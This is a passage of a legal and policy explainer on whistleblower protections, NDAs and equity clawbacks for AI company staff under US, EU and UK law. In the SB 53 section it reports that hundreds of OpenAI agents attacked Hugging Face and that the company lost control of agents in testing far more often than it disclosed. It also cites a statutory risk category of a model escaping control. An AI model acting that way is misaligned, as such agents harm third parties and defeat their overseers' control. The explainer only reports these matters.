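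Her protection against retaliation is narrower. The Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) that the 2010 law protects only people who have reported to the SEC, so it doesn't cover someone who has told only her manager. The older Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees who report suspected fraud to a supervisor at companies with listed shares. OpenAI's staff probably won't get that protection until the company lists.

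### Penalties for wording alone

The SEC can penalise a company for what a contract says, even if the company never used it against anyone. KBR, an engineering firm, had witnesses in internal investigations sign a confidentiality statement warning that they could lose their jobs if they discussed the matter with outsiders without the legal department's approval. The SEC (2015) knew of no instance in which KBR had stopped a report, but KBR paid $130,000 to settle the first case of this kind. This approach makes sense because there is no record of a report that such a warning prevents.

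The case closest to OpenAI's involved D. E. Shaw, a New York investment firm. The firm required about 400 departing employees to sign releases stating that they had filed no complaints with any government agency. Those who refused would not receive deferred pay and other benefits, which the SEC (2023) said were "sometimes worth millions of dollars". The firm paid $10 million.

D. E. Shaw had emailed all its staff in 2017 to say that they were free to talk to regulators. But it didn't change the releases until 2023, and it was still penalized despite the email.

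Monolith Resources, an energy and technology company in Nebraska, was private and had only 236 employees, according to *Think Because You Are a Private Company*. Its separation agreements let people file complaints with government agencies, but certain departing employees had to give up any award for doing so. Monolith paid $225,000 to settle with the SEC. The amount reflected its decision to tell former employees they could still collect awards. An SEC regional director said when announcing the settlement that "both private and public companies" must avoid discouraging reports (SEC, 2023).

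Awards can replace some of the pay that a whistleblower loses. If a tip leads to sanctions of more than $1 million, the SEC pays the whistleblower between 10% and 30% of what it collects. It normally starts from 30% if the award would be no more than $5 million and the whistleblower has done nothing to reduce it. If the SEC collected $10 million in sanctions, she could expect $3 million, enough to make up for the $2 million of vested equity in the earlier example.

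Few people receive such awards. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) records about 27,000 tips, including about 12,000 from just two people. The SEC granted awards to 48 people and denied them to 275. A tip about an illegal contract often pays nothing even if the SEC acts on it, because penalties like KBR's and Monolith's are far below the $1 million threshold.

KBR, D. E. Shaw and Monolith all settled without admitting the SEC's findings, so no judge had to decide whether giving up an award "impedes" a report. The SEC's view is reasonable, but another company could challenge it in court.

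### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

The SEC has used the rule much less since 2024. In January of that year, J.P. Morgan Securities agreed to pay $18 million over confidential agreements with its clients, according to the SEC's *J.P. Morgan to Pay $18 Million for Violating Whistleblower Protection Rule* (2024). The SEC also charged seven public companies together over their employment agreements. Jenner & Block's *Key Takeaways from the SEC’s Latest Enforcement Sweep* described those charges as penalising the "mere potential" to discourage whistleblowers. But whistleblower-rule cases were "notably absent" from the SEC's results for the year to September 2025, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Key Takeaways from the SEC’s FY 2025 Enforcement Results*.

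On 22 May 2026, the SEC brought a new case against the shoe retailer Foot Locker. About 148 departing employees, including senior executives, had signed agreements that let them take part in SEC investigations but barred them from collecting an award. The SEC's *In the Matter of Foot Locker, Inc* (2026) states that the agency knew of no attempt to enforce the term and of nobody who had stayed silent because of it. Foot Locker had begun removing the term before the SEC contacted it, but missed some templates.

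It paid $148,000, or $1,000 per contract. Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026) called this a significant decrease from many earlier penalties. *SEC Enforcement* (Ervine, 2026) quotes lawyers at Debevoise who think the current SEC may bring fewer of these cases but will still bring them over wording it sees as clearly illegal.

A penalty of this size would matter little to a leading AI company. At Foot Locker's rate, OpenAI would pay $500,000 for 500 of its old exit agreements, a third of what it spent on stock for an average employee in 2025. At D. E. Shaw's rate of about $25,000 per release, it would pay $12.5 million, or what it spent on stock for about eight employees. These figures are only rough, because the SEC doesn't set penalties at a fixed rate per agreement and D. E. Shaw's penalty also covered its contracts for new staff. Bad publicity and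 the cost of an investigation probably deter AI companies more than the fines do.

### The complaint about OpenAI

On 1 July 2024, the whistleblower lawyer Stephen Kohn wrote to Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, on behalf of "one or more anonymous and confidential" OpenAI whistleblowers who had recently filed a formal complaint. He asked the SEC to investigate.

Kohn alleged that four kinds of terms were illegal, according to Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* (2024):

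- non-disparagement clauses with no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC
- a requirement to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities
- a duty to keep secret agreements that themselves broke securities law
- a waiver of the payments that Congress had created for whistleblowers

The exit papers that Vox published support some of these allegations better than others. They make an exception for dealings with government agencies, which seems to resolve the objections about the SEC and the need for consent, although the complaint also covered OpenAI's employment agreements. The objection to the waiver of payments is much stronger, because Monolith and Foot Locker both paid penalties for a similar term.

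Kohn asked the SEC to make companies stop using illegal NDAs and tell current and former staff that the improper terms were void. He also wanted substantial fines, even for companies that had already corrected their contracts, action against any that had enforced the illegal terms or retaliated, and awards for the people who reported them. The request to notify everyone was especially useful, because a better template for new leavers doesn't help a former employee who believes an old clause still applies.

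OpenAI responded that its policies protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms, according to the Associated Press report carried by Newsday. Removing those terms did not affect the waiver of awards, which was in a separate part of the release.

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican who has long campaigned for whistleblowers, took up the complaint. His staff spoke to OpenAI's on 19 and 29 July and asked for records. On 1 August Grassley (2024) wrote to Sam Altman and asked him to answer three questions by 15 August. He asked whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive provisions from its agreements, and requested copies of the new versions. He asked how many employees had asked since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had let them. He also asked how many SEC investigations the company had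 faced since 2023, and the basis and outcome of each.

The question about employees' requests was of limited use, because if OpenAI answered "none", that could mean that nobody had anything to report, that people had gone to the authorities without asking, or that they were too frightened to ask. Grassley would learn more from the new agreements.

The SEC did not respond when the Associated Press asked about the complaint, and it doesn't usually confirm whether it is investigating a company. Its 2025 results include no whistleblower-rule cases, which suggests that the complaint led to no announced penalty that year. Outsiders may learn more if OpenAI publishes its IPO filing, since companies going public have to disclose significant government proceedings against them.

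### Trade secrets and suspected crimes

The SEC's rule covers only reports to the SEC. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, which Kohn's firm also cited against OpenAI, offers broader protection. Under 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), an employee can't face criminal or civil liability under trade-secret law for revealing a secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer. Her only purpose must be to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. She can also include the secret in a court filing if she files it under seal, which keeps it from the public.

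The suspected violation doesn't have to concern securities. A researcher who thinks her company is deceiving consumers could send internal test results to California's attorney general, for example, even if the results contain valuable details about the model. She could also show them to a lawyer first, to find out whether the company may have broken the law.

The immunity applies only to trade-secret claims, so a company might still sue an employee for breaking her NDA, though judges are reluctant to enforce a promise that hides a crime from the authorities. The immunity also doesn't excuse her for breaking into files she had no right to open.

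An employee who takes documents may have to prove that she did so for the right purpose. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company sued an employee who had taken documents and given them to his lawyer. He said he was investigating unlawful conduct, but a federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the case at the outset because the court did not yet know what the documents contained or how he planned to use them. An employee who takes only the documents she needs for her report is much safer than one who copies a whole folder.

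Employers must mention the immunity in any agreement about confidential information, or refer to a policy that explains it. A company that does neither can still sue the employee under the Act, but can't recover punitive damages or legal fees from her.

### Working conditions and severance terms

The National Labor Relations Act lets employees discuss their pay and working conditions, and act together to improve them, whether or not they have a union. Those conditions include harassment, discrimination and safety at work, according to the law firm Thompson Coburn (2026).

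The Act excludes supervisors, including people who use their own judgement to hire, discipline or direct others. It also excludes independent contractors and managers who shape company policy. It protects an engineer who trains models, but may not protect a research lead who assigns work and decides whom to hire. People in the meeting where a company decides to release a model are therefore among the least likely to have these rights.

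The main ruling on exit agreements is *McLaren Macomb* (2023). A Michigan hospital laid off eleven employees and offered them severance agreements with broad confidentiality and non-disparagement terms. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) ruled that an employer breaks the law just by offering such terms to employees whom the Act protects, because employees who accepted them would give up their right to discuss working conditions. A judge applied the same approach to Meta's severance agreements in 2024.

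The hospital appealed, and the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit enforced the order in *NLRB v. McLaren Macomb* (2024). It did so in light of the hospital's other violations, including bypassing the union, so the decision gives limited support to a general ban on broad severance terms.

OpenAI's 2024 release stated that employees kept their rights under the Act. The NLRB's general counsel, its chief prosecutor, had argued in 2023 guidance that such a statement doesn't necessarily make an overly broad clause lawful. Her successor withdrew that guidance in February 2025, as Venable's *Will the NLRB Revisit McLaren Macomb?* (2026) explains, but the withdrawal did not change the McLaren Macomb ruling itself.

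*McLaren Macomb* now looks unlikely to survive for long. Franczek's *NLRB Maintains McLaren Severance Agreement Standard for Now* (2026) reports that the NLRB applied it in April 2026, in a case about Prime Communications, only because the board lacked the three votes it traditionally requires to overturn a precedent. On 7 August the Senate confirmed another member, which gave Republicans a 3–1 majority.

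Later that month Crystal Carey, the current general counsel, listed the precedents she wants to change. Foley & Lardner's *A New NLRB Roadmap for Reversing McLaren Macomb* (2026) reports that she had already asked the NLRB to overrule *McLaren Macomb* in a case about Valley Radiology. A judge in that case had applied *McLaren Macomb* to a doctor's severance agreement. The NLRB's new majority overturned a precedent for the first time in September, on a different subject, according to Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*.

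*McLaren Macomb* remains binding until the NLRB overrules it in a decided case, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Watch This Space* (2026) points out. Taft's *A New NLRB Majority* (2026) predicted that the reversals would come one case at a time over the following 12 to 24 months, and that companies would regain the freedom to use narrow confidentiality and non-disparagement terms, with exceptions for employees' core rights. Employees could then still discuss their pay, but companies would have more room to offer severance in return for silence about other things.

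A departing employee generally has six months to challenge her agreement by filing a charge with the NLRB. For most people who signed OpenAI's old exit papers, that deadline passed long ago.

### Telling a newspaper about a lawful release

Suppose a researcher finds that a new model gives novices useful help with attacking water systems. Her managers read her results and release the model anyway. They have broken no law and told investors nothing false. She thinks the release is dangerous and wants to give her results to a newspaper. The older federal rules give her very little help, though California's SB 53 and the proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act deal specifically with AI.

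Rule 21F-17 doesn't protect her, because a journalist isn't a member of the SEC's staff and the release isn't a possible securities violation. Sending the results to the SEC first wouldn't make the interview safe either.

Even if the company had misled its investors, she would have to be careful about whom she told. Boeing fired two auditors who had talked to a Seattle newspaper about weaknesses in the company's financial controls. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), a federal appeals court ruled against them, holding that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects reports to supervisors, federal agencies and Congress, but not leaks to the media, even about the kind of problem the Act was meant to expose.

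The trade-secret immunity doesn't protect her either, because she would be giving the results to a reporter, not in confidence to an official or a lawyer, and she doesn't suspect a crime. If she believes the release is legal, the immunity may not cover showing the technical details to her own lawyer, though she can still get advice without sharing them.

Labour law comes closest to helping, because employees may talk to the press about their working conditions. Employees who aren't supervisors could complain publicly that managers made them work through the night to finish safety tests. But the law wouldn't protect them in the same way if they warned of a danger to people's drinking water, because that isn't a working condition.

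The Supreme Court drew a similar line in 1953. Technicians at a television station in Charlotte, North Carolina, were in a pay dispute and handed out leaflets attacking the quality of the station's programmes. The station fired ten of them, and the court upheld the firings because the leaflets attacked the company's product and had no stated connection to the workers' pay or conditions. A researcher who tells a newspaper only that her company's model is dangerous is in much the same position, and would have a better claim to protection if she complained about her hours.

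## What do the newer laws and bills add for AI employees?

The two main American measures written for AI staff protect only reports to officials and managers. They are California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill before Congress. Neither would protect a researcher who told a newspaper about a dangerous but lawful release. British and European Union law can protect disclosures to the press, under strict conditions. None of these measures has a rule about vested equity, so a former employee who still holds shares has to rely on general bans on retaliation.

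### Who can use California's SB 53?

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework.

Companies seldom publish how much computing power a model took, so staff may not know whether the law covers their employer. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, from the legal research institute LawAI, identified only two frontier developers from public information as of January 2026, OpenAI and xAI. Others may have qualified since.

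California's general whistleblower law already protects any employee who reports that her company has broken the Act. But only a "covered employee" is protected when she reports a danger that breaks no law. The Act defines her as "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Those incidents include harm from a catastrophe, a loss of control that injures someone, and the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) if the theft causes damage.

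Nobody yet knows how many people this definition covers. As LawAI points out, a broad reading would cover anyone who works on information security, since they help prevent theft of the model weights. A narrow reading would cover only safety staff who work on catastrophic risks, leaving out an engineer who trains a model and notices something alarming.

The new protections don't cover contractors, although AI companies often hire them to test models for dangerous abilities. Legislators removed contractors from the bill while narrowing it to meet opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Anthropic supported the narrowed bill, but two industry groups still opposed it, and three more opposed it unless legislators changed it further.

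Winshell (2025) criticised these late amendments in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. "Illusion" is too strong, because the Act created new legal duties and every employee can report her company for breaking them. The word better describes the protection for someone outside the safety team who sees a danger that breaks no law.

### How large must the danger be?

A covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe that her company's activities pose "a specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from a catastrophic risk. The law defines that as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do it in one of these ways:

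- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- escaping the control of its developer or user

The definition sets a minimum size for the harm but no minimum probability. An employee who sees a 2% chance of a thousand deaths can argue that the risk is "material", though a judge might disagree. If she is nearly certain that a model will contribute to 40 deaths and no serious injuries, she has no protection under this part of the law. She also can't add up deaths from separate incidents to reach the minimum.

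The researcher whose model helps novices attack water systems would probably fail this test even if thousands of people were at risk. The novices would be directing the attack, and LawAI concludes that the law doesn't cover cyberattacks directed by a human. She would have a better case if the model were helping them make a chemical weapon.

She might do better to look for a breach of the Act. A frontier developer must not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models, and a large developer must also follow its own safety framework. If OpenAI committed in its framework to a particular test before release and managers skipped it, any employee could report that to the attorney general without having to estimate how many people might die.

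Events in 2026 show how useful such a report could be. In July, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 did not apply to the attack. When California sued OpenAI in November, it relied on unfair competition and public nuisance law, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The state alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. An employee who knew the higher figure could have reported it much earlier. California law would have protected her if she reasonably believed the company's public statements about catastrophic risk were misleading.

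### What does SB 53 do to contracts?

SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the authority to investigate the problem. LawAI doubts that a member of Congress counts as a "federal authority". The law doesn't list journalists or outside researchers.

A frontier developer may not make or enforce a contract that prevents one of these reports. The older law mentions only rules, regulations and policies, so adding contracts is an improvement. But Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026), an opinion piece by two whistleblower lawyers, overstates the law by describing it as a ban on confidentiality agreements that stop employees from speaking publicly. A company can still enforce a lifelong non-disparagement clause against someone who gives an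 interview, as long as the clause lets her go to the authorities.

The text doesn't mention former employees either. If a company gives a safety researcher her exit agreement on her last day, the ban on restrictive contracts should apply because she is still an employee. If she signs it a week later, the company can argue that the ban no longer covered her.

Large frontier developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report inside the company. The company must update the employee who made the report every month and share reports with its officers and directors every quarter, except any officer or director the employee has accused. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing to keep releases on schedule. Regular reports to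 directors could make it harder for executives to dismiss such warnings without the board knowing. Still, a company can often guess who made a report if only a few people knew the facts, and the law doesn't explicitly forbid it from trying to identify them.

### Remedies under SB 53, and its use so far

An employee who sues for retaliation has to show that her report contributed to what the company did to her. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same even if she hadn't made the report. A judge can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and must consider the chilling effect on her colleagues. The order stays in force during an appeal.

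A quick court order could be the most useful remedy for an employee with equity. She could ask a judge to stop the company from cancelling her units, or to let her into a tender offer that closes before the trial. SB 53 doesn't mention staff equity, so she would need the judge to treat the cancellation or exclusion as retaliation. SB 53 does exclude lost equity value from property damage, but that exclusion concerns the $1 billion threshold for a catastrophe, so a scandal that wipes out a company's market value wouldn't count as one.

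Lawyers disagree about whether she could also recover her losses. The Bloomberg Government article criticizes the Act for not explicitly allowing it, and Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* predicts more litigation as a result. LawAI assumes she could get damages. California's older whistleblower law is in a chapter of the Labor Code that expressly preserves a right to damages, but SB 53 put its protections in a new chapter without that provision. Someone who reports lawbreaking can use the older law, so the doubt mainly affects people who report a danger that breaks no law.

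The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating, while a large developer that breaks its own safety framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million.

No employee is publicly known to have sued under SB 53. Reports to the attorney general are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders can't tell how many people have used SB 53. The attorney general must publish anonymised information about the reports each year from January 2027.

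Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that an outside watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to. Outsiders can notice when a document is missing, but they usually need an insider to tell them that a published one is false.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier models, in December 2025. It is due to take effect in January 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws of New York, California and Illinois as dealing with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The RAISE Act has no equivalent of SB 53's chapter on staff.

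AI employees in New York rely instead on section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which in several ways protects them better than SB 53 would. It covers former employees and many independent contractors, regardless of their job or how much computing power the company uses. They can report a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety" even if nobody has broken a law. LawAI notes that a danger to one person can be enough.

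The water-systems researcher could therefore take her results to a public agency if she worked in New York. She would first have to try to tell her employer, unless she reasonably believed the danger was imminent and serious or had another good reason not to. Section 740 doesn't protect an interview with a newspaper. It bans retaliation but doesn't expressly cancel NDAs.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

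The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), S. 1792, would give AI staff across the United States protection similar to New York's. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the bill on 15 May 2025.

The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors at any company that pays them. They could report a breach of federal law connected with AI, a security weakness that might let someone steal advanced AI, or "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. They would only need to reasonably believe that the problem exists.

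This standard is much wider than California's. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* gives the example of an employee who learns that a model makes users emotionally dependent and contributes to psychotic episodes. That is probably not a catastrophic risk under SB 53, but it could well be a danger to public health under the bill.

She could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the attorney general, any member of Congress, or someone in the company with the authority to act. As in California, the list doesn't include the press.

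The U.S. Senate bill states that no contract, policy or condition of employment can waive or alter the rights it would give employees, and an arbitration clause could not keep an employee out of court. The bill doesn't mention NDAs or non-disparagement clauses, but a company could not use either against an employee for making a protected report. Both would remain enforceable against other disclosures.

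The ban on retaliation applies to the terms of "employment or post-employment", which would help staff with equity. A company would probably be breaking the law if it cancelled a former employee's vested units, or kept her out of a tender offer, because she had gone to a regulator.

She would first have to complain to the Department of Labor, and could go to federal court if it made no final decision within 180 days. The bill allows up to six years for a court case, but its complaint procedure comes from an aviation safety law with a 90-day deadline. If that deadline applies, a former employee would have to complain soon after the company shut her out of a sale, even if it gave no reason.

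If she won, the company would have to reinstate her with the same seniority, give her twice her lost pay with interest, and cover her other losses and legal fees. Double pay is a strong remedy for someone the company has fired, but someone who had already left has no lost salary to double. She would need a court to award compensation for her units, or to restore them under a clause allowing "any other appropriate remedy".

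### Why the bill is still waiting

In June 2025, 22 groups wrote to support the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. The letter went to the chairman of the Senate's health and labour committee, which has to consider the bill first. Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to improve the bill in August 2026. Lau and colleagues reported that in September Republican senators blocked attempts to speed two other AI safety bills through the Senate.

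As of early December 2026, S. 1792 appears to still be in committee. If it hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Congress could also weaken existing protections. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a separate Senate draft would override state AI laws. It isn't clear whether the draft would override SB 53's protections for staff. If it did, and Congress didn't replace them, safety staff in California would lose their right to report a danger that breaks no law.

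### Proposed amendments

In July 2026, AIWI and the research group Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA) proposed changes to the bill. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) want the bill to pass but think it leaves important gaps.

One amendment would delete the words "failure to appropriately respond". Those words may require an employee to show both that a danger exists and that her company handled it badly. The company could point to almost any response, such as a meeting or a small change to the model, and argue that she had no protection. Federal employees only have to show a substantial and specific danger, a phrase courts have interpreted for three decades.

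Another amendment, modeled on the SEC's Rule 21F-17, would ban any NDA or non-disparagement clause that staff could reasonably understand as forbidding a protected report. Under the bill's current text, such a clause can stay in the contract, and an employee has to know that it doesn't bind her. The amendment would have made OpenAI's exit papers easier to challenge than the current bill would, because nobody would have had to report anything first.

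The proposal also adds "equity or equity-like compensation" to the pay that a company must double. Courts disagree about whether lost equity counts as pay. Gitau and colleagues cite *Shah v. Skillz Inc.*, in which a California court held that stock options are not wages. Suppose a company fires a researcher who earns $300,000 in salary and $1.5 million in stock each year, and she is out of work for a year. Double pay would be $600,000 if only salary counts and $3.6 million if the stock counts too.

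The amendment would help someone who has already left less. She would have to argue that the company still "owed" her the vested units it cancelled. A separate clause requiring companies to restore vested equity and let former staff take part in sales on equal terms would help her more.

Gitau and colleagues would also let an employee go public if she had already reported the problem and nobody had acted within a reasonable time, if she reasonably believed the danger was imminent and serious, or if official channels would be futile or lead to retaliation or a cover-up. She still could not disclose classified information. Gitau and colleagues acknowledge that letting employees go directly to the public would be unprecedented in the United States, so this is probably the hardest change to get through Congress.

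Other amendments would protect outside evaluators with access to a company's models, and staff who report breaches of state AI laws. Punishing an employee within 90 days of her report would count as retaliation unless the company could prove otherwise. Penalties could reach 1% of a company's worldwide revenue. For OpenAI in 2025, that would have been about $130 million, compared with California's $10,000 penalty. Managers who deliberately retaliated could go to prison.

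### What worries employers?

The published objections are mild so far. *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law*, a June 2025 note from Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, warned that companies could face complaints about biased algorithms, inadequate safeguards or "other subjective concerns". It said they might need to keep more internal messages, rewrite their NDAs and train managers. The firm was advising clients and did not speak for the industry.

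Its point about vagueness is partly right. Two competent engineers can disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate, and the bill would protect an employee whose belief was reasonable but wrong. A company might hesitate to dismiss a poor performer who had recently filed a weak complaint, and the proposed 90-day presumption would make that worse. But an employee would still need to reasonably believe there was a substantial and specific danger, so a general worry about AI would not qualify. The vaguest phrase in the bill, "appropriately respond", mostly helps employers.

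Compliance costs would be trivial for a leading AI company but would matter more to small firms. The bill defines AI so broadly that it could apply to a hospital or a shop that merely uses AI software. Congress could limit the new duties to large developers and still protect the people who know most about catastrophic risks.

### The European Union

Companies that offer AI models in the European Union have to follow its AI Act, wherever they are based. Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the Act has extended the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The European Commission opened a channel for anonymous reports in November 2025, so for about eight months insiders could use it without the directive's full protection.

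In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. It did not propose postponing Article 87 or the duties on developers of general-purpose models like ChatGPT. Delaying the high-risk rules would still narrow what staff can report, because a company can't breach rules that don't yet apply.

An employee has to connect the danger to a breach. This may not be hard at a leading AI company, because the Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including large-scale harm to public health and safety. A company that knew its model could help someone make a biological weapon and did nothing would probably be in breach.

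The directive covers current and former staff, contractors, shareholders and job applicants. It also protects colleagues and relatives who might suffer because of a whistleblower's report. Whistleblowers can go to a public authority without telling their employer first.

She can then go to the press if the authority takes no appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases. She doesn't have to wait if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an "imminent or manifest danger to the public interest", or that the authority is unlikely to deal with it, for instance because someone may destroy the evidence.

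An NDA doesn't make an employee liable if she reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. The directive doesn't mention equity, but it should cover cancelled units because it treats financial loss as a form of retaliation and requires full compensation under national law.

Each member state applies the directive through its own courts, so a researcher at Mistral in Paris can sue her employer in France. A researcher in San Francisco can send the Commission a report, but a European court would struggle to make a Californian company restore her equity units.

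### The United Kingdom

British law has restricted NDAs of this kind since 1999. Section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any term in an agreement with an employer that "purports to preclude the worker from making a protected disclosure". It applies to exit agreements as well as employment contracts, and to clauses like the lifelong one at Google DeepMind.

A worker must reasonably believe that her disclosure is in the public interest and that it tends to show certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger. One kind is that someone's health or safety "has been, is being or is likely to be endangered". No law has to be broken, and there is no minimum number of victims.

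The word "likely" could cause trouble for someone who warns of an improbable disaster. In *Kraus v Penna* (2004), an employment appeal tribunal interpreted the word in a neighbouring part of the law to mean more probable than not. A researcher who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 5% might not meet that standard. She could argue that a 5% chance of mass death already endangers people.

Telling her employer or a lawyer is the easiest way to get protection. She can also go to an official body on a government list, if the matter falls within its responsibilities. The list includes the Health and Safety Executive and the Information Commissioner but no dedicated AI safety regulator, so she may have trouble finding the right body.

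The conditions for going to a newspaper are stricter. She must reasonably believe that what she says is substantially true, and she can't do it for personal gain, such as by selling her story. She also generally needs to have already raised the matter with her employer or a listed body, or to fear retaliation or a cover-up. Neither is required if the failure is "exceptionally serious". In every case a tribunal decides whether going to the press was reasonable, and it probably wouldn't consider it reasonable to publish a dangerous method in full.

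Courts have extended these protections to former workers, including for disclosures they make after leaving. A tribunal can award uncapped compensation, which matters to someone with a large equity stake.

Wynn-Williams wants Britain to go well beyond its government's November 2026 plans to restrict NDAs that conceal crimes and harassment. Those plans would help a DeepMind researcher whose manager had harassed her, but they don't concern AI risk, so she would still depend on the 1996 Act if she wanted to warn about a model.

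### A former employee with unsold shares

Suppose a member of a safety team has left a private AI company with $2 million of vested units, having promised never to criticise it. She has good evidence that the company's newest model gives expert-level help with biological weapons, and that managers know and have done nothing. She wants to tell an official, and to go to a newspaper if nothing happens. The table shows how she would fare under each law.

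| Measure | Protects former staff? | Report to an official | Then a newspaper | Overrides her contract? | Her unsold units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Not mentioned | Protected if a court counts her as an employee | No | For covered reports only | Not mentioned; a judge might block retaliation |
| New York, section 740 | Yes | Protected, usually after she tries to tell the company | No | Not expressly | Not mentioned; general ban on retaliation |
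| S. 1792 (not yet law) | Yes | Protected | No | For protected reports | Not mentioned; covers "post-employment" retaliation |
| EU directive | Yes | Protected if the company has breached the AI Act | Yes, after three to six months, or at once in an emergency | Yes, if disclosure was necessary | Full compensation under national law |
| UK, 1996 Act | Yes | Protected if she finds the right listed body | Yes, if reasonable in the circumstances | Yes, for protected disclosures | No upper limit on compensation |

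In California, her first step is riskier than it looks because the state's new law doesn't mention former employees. She would be safer if she had reported through the company's internal channel or to the attorney general before she resigned. She could also look for a false statement to investors, which she could report to the SEC even after leaving the company.

S. 1792 would make that first step much cheaper. In the earlier example, a former employee with $2 million of units faced an expected cost of $240,000 for speaking. If the bill raised her chance of winning in court from 50% to 80% and made the company pay her legal costs when she won, the expected cost would fall to $88,000. It would probably fall further, because companies would be less willing to retaliate.

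The bill would not protect her from the consequences of the newspaper interview. The company could treat the interview as a separate breach of her promise, even if she repeated only what she had already told the regulator. If it then cancelled her units, it would say it was punishing her for the interview, not the report. She would have to prove that the report had contributed to the decision.

She also can't choose the most favourable law, because her rights depend mainly on where she worked. If a colleague in London had read the same test results, section 43J could protect him if he spoke to the newspaper, but she would risk her $2 million by confirming his story.

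## When is it fair for an AI company to restrict what its staff say?

American law mostly lets an AI company punish a researcher who tells a newspaper about a dangerous but lawful model, but that doesn't settle whether the punishment is fair. Companies have good reasons to keep some information secret and much weaker reasons to forbid criticism. In June 2024 a group of AI employees proposed rules for telling the two apart, and critics thought the rules would let too many secrets out.

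### What may a company keep secret?

An AI company spends heavily to learn how to train a good model. If any employee could take the method to a competitor, the company would have less reason to do the research. This argument justifies secrecy about things a competitor could use, but most NDAs cover much more than that.

William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, distinguished trade secrets from other confidential information in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*. He defined trade secrets as information about how a company's systems work that would help someone copy them. Confidential information also includes internal discussions and safety work that gives no competitive advantage. He imagined a company whose staff say openly at work that they don't care whether its AI makes fair decisions. An employee who repeated this outside the company would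 break a typical NDA, but a competitor would learn nothing useful from it.

Security is a stronger reason for secrecy, because a leak could hurt the public as well as the shareholders. Someone who steals a model's weights can remove its safeguards, and someone who reads exactly how a model helped with a weapon may be able to follow the same steps. Once such details are public, nobody can take them back. But an employee can usually give a warning without them. She can say that the model gave expert-level help with a pathogen and that managers released the model anyway, without naming the pathogen. However, outsiders can't check such a vague claim, and the company can deny it.

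Companies also need staff to be frank with each other. An engineer who expects her doubts to appear in a newspaper may stop writing them down, and a leaked discussion can expose colleagues' private lives. These are good reasons to keep names and personal messages confidential, but they don't justify hiding what the company decided. Frank discussion also does little good if managers can ignore every doubt without any outsider finding out.

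### Can an employee sell her silence?

A well-paid adult might choose to give up her right to criticise a company in return for money, even if the company has no good reason for secrecy. People sell many other freedoms. Garfield (1998), in *Promises of Silence*, quoted an English legal scholar who some thirty years earlier had called "the extent to which one can sell one's silence" an unresolved question. Garfield found the question largely unexplored in America too.

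A researcher who demands $1 million from her old company to keep quiet about a dangerous model may be committing blackmail, but if the company offers her the same sum, the deal is normally lawful. The Prindle Institute's *Non-Disclosure Agreements and the Ethics of Paying for Silence* describes buying an accuser's silence as common and "legally above board". Treating the two differently protects companies from threats, but the public knows equally little after either payment.

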